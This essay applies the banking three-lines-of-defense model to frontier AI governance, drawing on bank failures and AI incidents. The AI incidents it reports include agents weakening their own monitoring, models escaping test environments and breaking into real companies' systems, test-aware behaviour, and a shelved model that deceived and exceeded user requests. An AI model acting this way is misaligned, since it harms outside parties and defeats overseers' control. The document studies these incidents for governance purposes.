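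SVB's directors had little experience of large banks, and one told supervisors that controls always lag growth. Supervisors found that the board's risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other executives in the room. The risk and audit committees also relied heavily on the chief executive's opinion when they assessed the chief risk officer and chief auditor, so the two people whose job was to question management depended on the chief executive for a good review.

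Legal Dive reports that the board's risk committee more than doubled its meetings in 2022, to 18. The committee also heard about the breaches of the interest rate limit. The Federal Reserve's reviewers found no evidence that the full board did, because the board had not included that measure in its statement of acceptable risk. Managers did not properly highlight the cash problem in their updates to the board until November 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* blames managers for giving the full board too little information and the board for not holding them to account.

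Outside supervisors saw many of these faults but acted slowly. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. In one from November 2021, supervisors criticized the risk function and internal audit for weak oversight of the bank's cash. They then worked for more than seven months on an informal enforcement action and had not delivered it when the bank collapsed. They had let SVB's strong profits outweigh their concerns. When they downgraded the bank's governance rating in August 2022, they still agreed that its safety did not appear to be under threat.

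Weak lines of defense were only part of the reason Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) lists an ineffective line-of-defense framework alongside a narrow customer base, rapid growth and a badly communicated plan to raise capital. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, which gave customers a reason to withdraw their money at the first bad news. Better risk officers might have reduced the bond losses, but the bank would still have had customers who were in close contact with each other.

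### Does a failed bank refute the model?

The many failures and cases of misconduct at banks with three lines are weak evidence that the model does not work, because almost every bank has three lines. In the survey cited earlier, 96% of financial institutions in the German-speaking countries said they had implemented the model. If, purely as an illustration, 960 of 1,000 banks used it and it cut the chance of failure from 2% to 1%, we would expect about ten failures among those banks and about one among the other 40. More than 90% of the failed banks would have had three lines, even though the model had halved the risk.

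Averted failures are also hard to see. If a risk officer persuades a bank to sell its long-term bonds in time, no inspector general investigates, and the officer may be remembered only for costing the bank some profit. The same will be true when an AI company delays a release and fixes a fault that outsiders never hear about.

A failure can still teach something if one asks whether the design or its execution was at fault. A bad design fails even when everyone does what it requires, while bad execution means that people did not do what it requires. ACCA, an accountants' association, leans toward execution. It says staff behavior arguably explains disasters such as SVB and Archegos better than flaws in policies or processes do. Comparing the findings at SVB with the IIA's 2020 text gives a more mixed picture.

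| Finding at SVB | What the model requires | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors left the second line out of two annual plans | Internal audit checks the first two lines | Execution |
| The audit committee relied on the chief executive to judge the chief auditor | The head of audit answers to the board | Execution |
| The risk committee relied on the chief executive to judge the chief risk officer | The second line belongs to management | Mostly design |
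| Risk committees could only advise | The second line may challenge, with no mention of a veto | Design |
| The full board apparently never heard of the breached limit | Management reports on risk, with no trigger or deadline | Both |
| Executive pay took no account of risk | No specific rule on executives' pay | Design |

SVB's failure gives some support to both defenders and critics of the model. A bank that had followed the model faithfully would have discovered its weak second line much earlier. But it could still have had a chief risk officer who depended on the chief executive, committees without power and managers whose pay rewarded the wrong things.

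If many companies fail to carry out a design in the same way, the design is partly to blame. The Commission in 2013 and the supervisors in 2022 both found risk staff with too little authority, at different banks in different countries. A model that relies on people with less status and no vote to restrain higher-status people who have one should include some way to offset that disadvantage.

### What a fair comparison would need

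Researchers could test whether the three lines model reduces harm by comparing companies of similar size, growth and business. They would need to measure how well each company runs the three lines before knowing how it fares, because it is too easy to find weak lines in a company that has already failed. They would also need to measure harm to customers and the public as well as to the company. Counting the faults each line catches would also help, since near misses are far more common than disasters.

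The closest thing to such a study measured financial performance instead. Schuett cites Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi, who in 2022 examined the 500 largest companies in Denmark and found that those that adhered more closely to first-line and second-line practices tended to perform better.

This is mildly encouraging for a company that worries about the cost of the model, but it does not settle whether the model makes anyone safer. Profitable companies can afford more risk staff, so the performance may explain the practices as easily as the practices explain the performance. The finding also leaves out internal audit. Above all, profit is a poor measure of risk, particularly of risk to others. SVB reported record earnings in 2021, so a study of financial performance that year would have counted it as a success, and those earnings were one reason supervisors were slow to act.

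Later surveys do not fill the gap either. The late 2025 survey that the IIA reported only counts how many organizations use the model. The evidence on internal audit alone is better, but it cannot show what the second line adds.

Changes in the law might allow a more informative comparison. In 2019 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its stricter bank standards from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. Those standards included rules on risk management and risk committees, and researchers could compare banks on either side of the threshold. But the standards also covered capital, cash reserves and stress tests, so it would be hard to tell which requirements had caused any difference.

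AI companies will not provide a large sample, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they differ in almost every way. It is more practical to examine what each line catches at these companies and whether the lines tend to miss the same problems.

### When one cause defeats all three lines

Adding lines seems to make a company much safer because the chances of a miss multiply. Suppose each line misses 20% of faults and the misses are independent, meaning that a fault missed by one line is no more likely to be missed by the next. All three lines then miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of faults, or eight in every 1,000.

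In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once, so their miss rates cannot simply be multiplied together. Suppose that each line still misses 20% of faults, but 30% of each line's misses have a single cause that makes all three lines miss the same faults. That cause lets through 0.3 × 0.2, or 6% of all faults, however many lines there are. The remaining misses are independent and let through (0.7 × 0.2)³, or about 0.3%. The total is about 6.3%, nearly eight times the 0.8% that would get through if all the misses were independent, even though each line's miss rate is the same. Two fully independent lines would miss only 4%.

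Varying the assumptions shows where improvements would help. All the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent rates in an AI company.

| Illustrative assumption | Faults that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three lines, all misses independent | 8 |
| Three lines, 30% of misses share one cause | 63 |
| The same, but each line halves its independent misses | 60 |
| The same as the second row, plus two more lines blinded by the same cause | 60 |
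| Three lines, only 10% of misses share one cause | 26 |
| The same as the second row, plus one check with a 20% miss rate that the cause does not affect | 13 |

Reducing the lines' shared cause of failure helps a great deal, and so does adding one check of a truly different kind. Making every line more diligent hardly helps if the shared cause remains.

Several causes of SVB's failure each affected more than one safeguard. Rapid growth overwhelmed the risk function, the auditors and the board at about the same time. Strong profits reassured nearly everyone, including the supervisors. The chief executive's opinion influenced how the board judged both people who were supposed to provide an independent view.

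The arithmetic also helps assess the main rival to the three lines model, the "five lines of assurance." Schuett traces it to several scholars and organizations, citing Leech and Hanlon's 2016 paper. Coggle's *governance structures for risk management*, a set of unsigned study notes, describes the five lines plainly. Three are close to those in the three lines model: the working units, the risk and compliance specialists, and internal audit. The other two are senior management, including the chief executive, and the board. Another proposal has four lines, with external auditors and supervisors as the fourth.

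The five-line version has the clear advantage of treating the board and chief executive as people who can fail at managing risk. In the IIA's diagram, the board receives reports from the lines but isn't one of them. At SVB, the five-line version would have rightly directed attention to the board and chief executive. The White House Accord similarly counts a board committee as one of its four layers. According to Schuett, Davies and Zhivitskaya object that more lines would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want another restructuring. Despite their doubts about the three lines, they consider them the most carefully worked-out system so far.

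The more serious problem is that the added lines may share the weaknesses of the existing ones. SVB's directors and chief executive saw the same profits as everyone else. If whatever keeps the three existing lines from seeing faults also affects the two new ones, the table suggests that the new lines would catch only about three more faults in 1,000.

### Shared causes in an AI company

The most obvious shared cause of failure in an AI company is that all three lines rely on the same evaluations. Engineers run a set of tests on a new model, the risk team reads the scores, and internal auditors confirm that the tests took place and that nobody altered the results. All three can do this carefully and still miss a dangerous ability that the tests don't reveal. The model might have needed better tools or more attempts, or it might behave differently when it recognizes a test. A risk team that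 designs some of its own tests has a better chance of finding such an ability, provided it has the computing power promised under the European code.

Pay could also bias all three lines in the same direction. If engineers, risk officers and auditors all hold shares in the company, a delayed release may cost each of them money, and even honest people may lean toward release when a result is ambiguous. The Parliamentary Commission blamed bankers' pay for rewarding short-term success, and SVB paid its executives without regard to risk, but shares could extend the problem to risk officers and auditors, who are supposed to be independent. A company could pay its auditors and risk staff mostly in cash, or at least make sure their bonuses do not depend on release dates.

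The third is specific to AI. Engineers may use the company's best model to write code, the risk team may use the same model to review it, and the auditors may use it to search the records for anything suspicious. A type of error that the model fails to recognize can then pass through all three checks. Using separate copies of the model does not solve this, because they miss the same errors. A model from another developer would probably differ more, but models trained on similar data may also make similar mistakes. People would still need to examine some cases themselves, including some that the model has marked as harmless.

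A company can plant faults to find out whether its three lines tend to miss the same ones. For example, it could leave a known weakness in a test version of an AI agent, or enter a wrong score in a practice release file, and record which lines notice. Twenty or thirty such trials would be enough to show this, though not to give precise rates. The people who plant the faults should keep the list from everyone being tested and from any AI model they use.

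## The first line: developers, operators and the AI agents that work for them

The first line owns the risks of the AI systems it builds and runs. A risk owner has to know about the risk and have both the authority and a reason to act on it. Everyone else has to know who the owner is.

Knowledge of a risk and the authority to act on it help only if the same person has both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from Fraser and Suzor and adds that the AI supply chain tends to separate the two. A developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customers may not know about the weaknesses. The same separation can happen inside one company. An engineer may notice that an agent sometimes deletes files it should leave alone, but only the product manager can delay the release, and the product manager may never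 hear about the problem.

An owner who is able to act may still not do so. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, who in 2015 listed misaligned incentives in the first line among the model's main weaknesses in finance. When profit and safety conflicted, firms had usually rewarded risk-takers for choosing profit. A more mundane problem is that a responsibility may have no named owner. The Parliamentary Commission wanted banks to solve this by giving each key responsibility to one person.

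### Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts

In 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay regulators $185 million because its employees had opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorization, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. Its independent directors hired a law firm to investigate and published the results in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

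The trouble started with sales targets in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Its leaders expected the number of accounts and cards sold to grow every year. They called their targets "50/50 plans" because they thought only half the regions could meet them. Managers ranked employees against each other, and in some areas called them several times a day to ask about sales. Accounts that nobody wanted counted toward the year's total, which raised the next year's target, so employees had to open even more.

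The first line knew about the problem. The division tracked the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Regional managers complained for years that the targets encouraged bad sales. By November 2013, the division's head of strategic planning, who was responsible for the targets, knew of roughly 1,000 sales-related dismissals a year and thought the number was favorable.

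The first line also had authority. Wells Fargo told its divisions to run their business "like you own it", and Carrie Tolstedt, who led the Community Bank, could have lowered the targets at any time. But she saw them as the source of the division's success. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending an aggressive January sales campaign would hurt sales for the whole year.

The division had its own risk staff, but they answered mainly to the head of the business whose risks they assessed. The bank's chief risk officer depended on the division's risk officer for information and could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt. When Tolstedt learned that a regional head had discussed sales pressure with the chief risk officer, she told the regional head to stop. According to the directors, Tolstedt and the division's risk officer also kept the number of dismissals from the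 board. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the division's total and was told 230. The directors first heard of the 5,300 dismissals through the settlements in September 2016.

The division's leaders also treated each dismissal as a case of one dishonest employee and rarely asked why there were so many. An AI company could make the same mistake if it corrected each bad action by an agent but never asked what the agent's training had rewarded.

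The four directors who oversaw the investigation had a reason to stress what managers had hidden from them. A firm that advises shareholders had recommended votes against all four, and the report came out two weeks before the shareholders' meeting. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) objects that the investigation was called independent but was in practice in-house. Tolstedt, on her lawyers' advice, declined to be interviewed. The figures on deposits and dismissals are harder to explain away, and they support the main finding about sales targets.

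Wells Fargo then abolished the targets and moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central risk department in 2016. Both changes were necessary, because if the bank had only moved the risk staff, they would have seen more, but the old targets would still have pushed employees to open unwanted accounts.

### What a research lead gains from a release

Research leads at AI companies work toward targets that reward speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it needs new models to sell.

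A research lead feels this pressure in smaller ways. Chips are scarce, and a team with impressive results has a better case for getting more of them. Another two weeks of safety testing uses chips without making the model more capable. Owning shares in the company adds to the pressure. It also gives the lead some reason for caution, since a serious accident could make the shares worth much less. But more testing is certain to cause delay, while the accident may never happen or may mostly hurt people outside the company.

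Changing bonuses might not be enough. When Wells Fargo employees explained why they broke the rules, they cited pressure from managers most often and their bonuses less often. A research lead with a fixed salary can still dread being the person who let a competitor release first.

First-line teams sometimes choose safety over speed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after the model began trying to please an imagined reviewer instead of just doing its tasks. In April the company stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. These environments are the simulated tasks on which models practice and earn rewards, and staff found problems in over 10% of them.

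The same account shows that pressure can create risks that nobody deliberately accepts. Before the freeze, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. These details come from Anthropic itself, but a company has little reason to invent failings of its own.

### Agents as first-line workers

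The first line now includes AI systems as well as people. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports from Anthropic's filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Engineers would have to read more than 45 times as fast as in 2024 to review it all, or leave nearly all of it unread.

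Claude also directs some of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and other press reports). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is much less reliable than a count of code. But Claude's judgment about research has improved. In an internal experiment on what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

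An agent can carry out controls, such as testing every code change or blocking payments above a limit, and will probably do so more consistently than a tired engineer. Accountability is different, because somebody has to explain a decision and bear the consequences. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model asked for its reasons will give a plausible explanation that may be unrelated to how it reached the decision. An agent also has no salary or career to lose. The company can retrain it after a failure, which may prevent the next one, but the prospect of retraining does not deter an agent the way the prospect of dismissal deters a manager.

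So a person has to remain the owner. Reed and colleagues distinguish between setting a goal, which the user does, and choosing the means, which the agent does. They warn that the law usually holds people responsible for risks they could foresee and prevent, and that agents make risks harder to foresee and prevent. Naming a manager as the owner of thousands of actions the manager never sees doesn't give that manager knowledge of them or control over them. The manager can more reasonably answer for which tasks the agents get, what they are allowed to do and how much of their work somebody checks.

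The manager also has to make sure that agents can't change those checks. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### Teams of agents and the named safety lead

People in a group often leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents do this too. The researchers gave the same software task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

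In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which patients in intensive care should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 would cost $108,000, an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients, before counting the cost of the other 73. The agents therefore could not meet both goals.

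Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for the other two models. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company evidently cannot assume that a model tested alone will be as safe in a team of copies, or that a model tested on one task will be as safe on another.

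Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the records of each run. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. Each agent had done its own part and treated the whole program as someone else's job. The table compares several arrangements with the ordinary team, across all five models.

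| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The project manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file, including other agents' work. The document, by contrast, set out safety requirements for everyone and seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

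Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling them to refer safety concerns to the project manager, or having agents review each other's work with safety in mind. In this experiment, it helped more to make safety one agent's job and give that agent the power to do it than to make safety everyone's job, as companies often do with their staff.

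I would not lean too hard on the percentages in the last column.

The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. A safety lead without the document gave uneven results on two of the models. The study covers only Claude.

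A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, included some ethically dubious requests. For these tasks, the researchers added an ethics lead that had authority over the team but was outside its normal chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, that lead alone raised the team's ethics scores above the single agent's.

These leads were also AI agents, running on the same model as the rest of the team. Appointing a lead ensures that something checks the whole system, but the lead may share the team's blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure. A person still has to answer for the result.

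### Who was responsible for the internet connection?

Responsibility can also fall between two companies. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first three appear in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built the test environments. Claude's task in each test was to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that there was no internet access, but there was. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public library,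 and 15 real systems ran it. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test environment. It found the three incidents within two days of starting its review. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, it found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. That incident happened in January, about six months before the review began.

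Either company could have caught the open connection. Anthropic lists checks that both could have made, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand or reading the records more thoroughly. Its July report does not identify anyone whose job was to confirm that the environment was sealed. Irregular had built the environment, while Anthropic knew the most about what its models could do and decided whether to run them there. The most likely explanation is that each company relied on the other to check, though "misunderstanding" could refer to several kinds of mistake.

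Anthropic had done better with environments that had clear owners. During the April freeze, it asked the owners of its training environments to test and repair them, and it returned repaired environments to training only after a new review. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Anthropic admits that its security effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

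Someone also needed to be responsible for the models' behavior. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward believing the internet was simulated, and that they had pursued their task recklessly. Its tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. A sealed environment would have prevented the break-ins, but the team responsible for the connection could not have fixed the models, and checking Irregular's network was not a job to expect of the people who train them.

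Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside partners and resumed them under new rules. Test environments must have no internet access by default, and any exception needs separate arrangements. Before a test, the partner has the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision. Instructions must specify what the model may not do, rather than make possibly false claims about its surroundings. Anthropic also built an automatic monitor for its own tests that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

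Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is right because Anthropic can refuse to supply the model. The new rules require a check of the environment before every evaluation, but Anthropic does not say who must confirm that it happened. A named Anthropic employee could sign off on each environment and have the authority to cancel the test if the partner cannot show that the connection is closed.

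## The second line: challenge from people outside the project

The named owner of a risk can still misjudge it, or play it down because a launch date is close. The second line exists so that someone outside the project questions the owner's judgment. Its value depends on what happens when the two disagree, which the IIA's model leaves each company to decide.

### Six powers, from advice to veto

A company can give its risk team powers ranging from a right to offer advice to a right to block a release. The table applies six such powers to the earlier example, in which the risk team wanted two more weeks of testing and the head of product did not.

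| Power | What the risk team can do | What follows if the head of product disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Suggest two more weeks | Nothing has to happen |
| Monitor | See the test results directly, without asking | The risk team knows about the problem but cannot act on it |
| Challenge | Object formally before the decision | The head of product hears the objection and may ignore it |
| Require a reply | Demand a written answer | The head of product signs a statement of reasons, which goes into the release file |
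| Delay | Hold the release for a fixed period | The release waits while the dispute goes to the chief executive or the board |
| Veto | Block the release | The release stays blocked unless someone more senior lifts the veto |

When managers overrule a unit that only advises, there may be no record of the disagreement. The unit gives much of its advice in meetings and messages, and the release file may record only that somebody consulted the risk team. An auditor who reads the file a year later cannot tell whether the team agreed. A director who never heard of the dispute has no reason to ask about it. The advisers may also soften their advice over time, because they lose goodwill by repeatedly losing the same argument.

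Requiring the manager to answer a challenge in writing fixes much of this and takes perhaps an hour. The manager has to think of a reason that will still look sensible after an accident, and auditors can check the reply.

A veto is more contentious. A risk team with a veto gets blamed if a release it approved leads to an accident, but gets little credit if the product succeeds, so it may block too much. Engineers may also worry less about a danger once someone else has to approve their work. But a team without the power to stop a release has to persuade people who usually have more status.

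Briefly delaying the release and automatically sending the dispute to the board avoids most of these problems. The directors hear the objection before managers can release the product, but the risk team cannot cancel it. This suits release decisions but would be useless for an agent's live actions.

### HBOS: risk staff without standing

Formal powers are of little use to people who would suffer for using them. HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 from Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, lent heavily on commercial property and needed a rescue in 2008. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013) that the bank's corporate division lost £25 billion on bad loans between 2008 and 2011, about a fifth of its 2008 loan book.

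The Commission called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness". The central risk staff had lower status than the divisions that made the loans. Successive heads of risk lacked experience in risk management. They also knew their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank, so the executives they were supposed to challenge might later decide whether to give them a job.

Britain's two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, came to a similar view in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). They found that the board and the control functions had not effectively challenged the executives' pursuit of rapid growth.

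Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004. In 2009 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HBOS had dismissed him for warning it about its sales culture and the speed of its growth. HBOS denied this, and KPMG, the accounting firm it had asked to investigate, had sided with the bank. Most people first heard Moore's claims after HBOS had failed.

A veto might not have saved HBOS, because its heads of risk would also have needed enough experience to know when to use it and to be secure enough in their careers to use it against powerful colleagues. An AI company has the same problem if its safety reviewers hope to lead a model team one day.

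### The London Whale: limits that nobody enforced

JPMorgan, the largest American bank, had exact numerical risk limits and still lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. A London team in the bank's Chief Investment Office ran the portfolio and took positions so large that other traders called one team member "the London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the affair in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

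The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. Between January 1 and April 30, the Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times, about four times per trading day. The bank's monitoring recorded these breaches, but nobody made the traders shrink their positions. Managers let breaches continue, raised limits or disputed the risk measures.

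One of the measures was value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under fairly normal conditions. In January the trades pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits, and the chief executive approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit. At the end of the month, the office began using a new formula that one of its own analysts had developed. The formula halved the portfolio's measured risk overnight, although the trades were the same, and gave the traders room to take on more risk.

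The formula turned out to have calculation errors and rely on staff entering data by hand. In May the bank went back to the old formula and corrected the office's reported average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

In February, another measure had projected with remarkable accuracy that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". Nobody had to overrule the second line here, because its own staff had come to share the traders' opinion of the trades.

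Silicon Valley Bank's managers later changed their assumptions in much the same way. A limit does not restrain people who can change how the company measures the risk. AI companies have many chances to do this, since they choose how many attempts a model gets at a dangerous task, which faulty questions to drop from a test and what score counts as crossing a threshold. Some changes are improvements, so companies should allow them, but only after the new measure has run alongside the old one and someone outside the project has approved the switch. This would give the risk team a veto over measurement alone, which is easier for a company to accept than a veto over releases.

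### Who reviews frontier models

AI companies rarely use the term "second line", but most have a person or group with a similar task. OpenAI has published the clearest rules. It describes its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or their designee appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for a year and can be reappointed.

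The group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It can ask for more evaluation or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and does not have to wait for the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The Decoder reports that the committee can also delay a release.

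So the group can monitor and challenge, but it cannot delay or veto. It has the final say only on the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. This authority is important because the threat models determine what the company tests for.

OpenAI should have a record of any recommendation that is overruled, because it promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary. However, the chief executive has no explicit duty to answer the group in writing, and if a decision is made without the group, there may be no recommendation to document.

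OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, comes closer to requiring a reply. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that might change. The group's recommendations inform this justification, but the justification does not have to address any advice the chief executive rejected.

OpenAI has also reorganized the staff who do the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that, at the end of July, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. In both accounts, separate senior staff now lead the work on different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological threats. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

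 Constantin objects that no single team now sees the whole picture, which makes Jain's own overview more important.

These rules may not last. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way.

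Anthropic gives the job to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer approves decisions about training and release and, with the chief executive, makes the final judgment on a model's capabilities and safeguards. On paper, that is close to a veto. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, had the expertise and standing that HBOS's heads of risk lacked. But he was also Anthropic's chief science officer, a role Schuett places at the top of the first line, so he was not an outsider to the research.

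Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, one or more of them must approve a response plan when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Senior executives, including co-founder Shane Legg, have led these councils, so the councils have influence but little independence from management.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 assigns owners to risks, which is first-line work, but sets up no separate body to challenge those owners.

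| Company and version | Reviewer | Who appoints the reviewer | Recommends or decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Recommends | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Decides with the chief executive | Not specified |
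| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal councils | Not specified | Approves the response plan | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Not specified | Informs a leadership team | The leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | No separate body | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The dates matter because companies revise these documents often, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the versions compared, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave their reviewers more power than OpenAI did, but OpenAI was more open about who could overrule its reviewers. This helps an auditor or a regulator, who can ask the chief executive about a particular decision.

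### Who knows enough to object?

Banks have had trouble finding people who are both independent and competent enough to challenge the first line. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto's complaints that second-line staff work too close to the people seeking profits and adopt their attitude to risk, and that they often lack the skills to question what the first line does. Fixing one problem can make the other worse, because moving risk staff further from the traders protects their independence but leaves them knowing less about the trades.

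The difficulty is greater at a frontier AI company. A reviewer needs recent experience with similar models to judge whether testers have found everything a new model can do. Most people with that experience are the testers' colleagues, and some may have been on the testers' team a few months earlier.

Schuett objects to using technical safety teams as the second line because they rarely see risk management as their job. Training could overcome this, and he suggests workshops for companies that use these teams anyway. A more serious difficulty is that safety researchers often build the filters and monitors that the second line has to assess, so they would be judging their own work.

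The opposing view is that nobody outside the project understands the risk well enough to notice when a test is too easy. Schuett expects that companies will have to either hire AI experts and train them in risk management or hire risk managers and teach them about AI. Hiring AI experts seems better for judging frontier models, because risk management methods are written down, while much of the knowledge about new models comes from working with them.

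Schuett's advice is therefore sound for whole teams but too broad for individuals. A company could move a few safety researchers into the risk department for two years, let the head of risk set their pay, and bar them from assessing anything they helped build. Researchers who hoped to return would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the research leads, which was part of the problem at HBOS. Making some of the risk posts permanent, and as senior and well paid as those in research, would reduce that pressure.

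Outside experts can help too. OpenAI's advisory group may ask for independent opinions on the evidence it receives, although it does not have to.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The decision is good evidence that an internal objection can stop a frontier release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back for instructions.

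When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it still had new products to sell. Stopping a release would be harder for a company whose rivals had just overtaken it.

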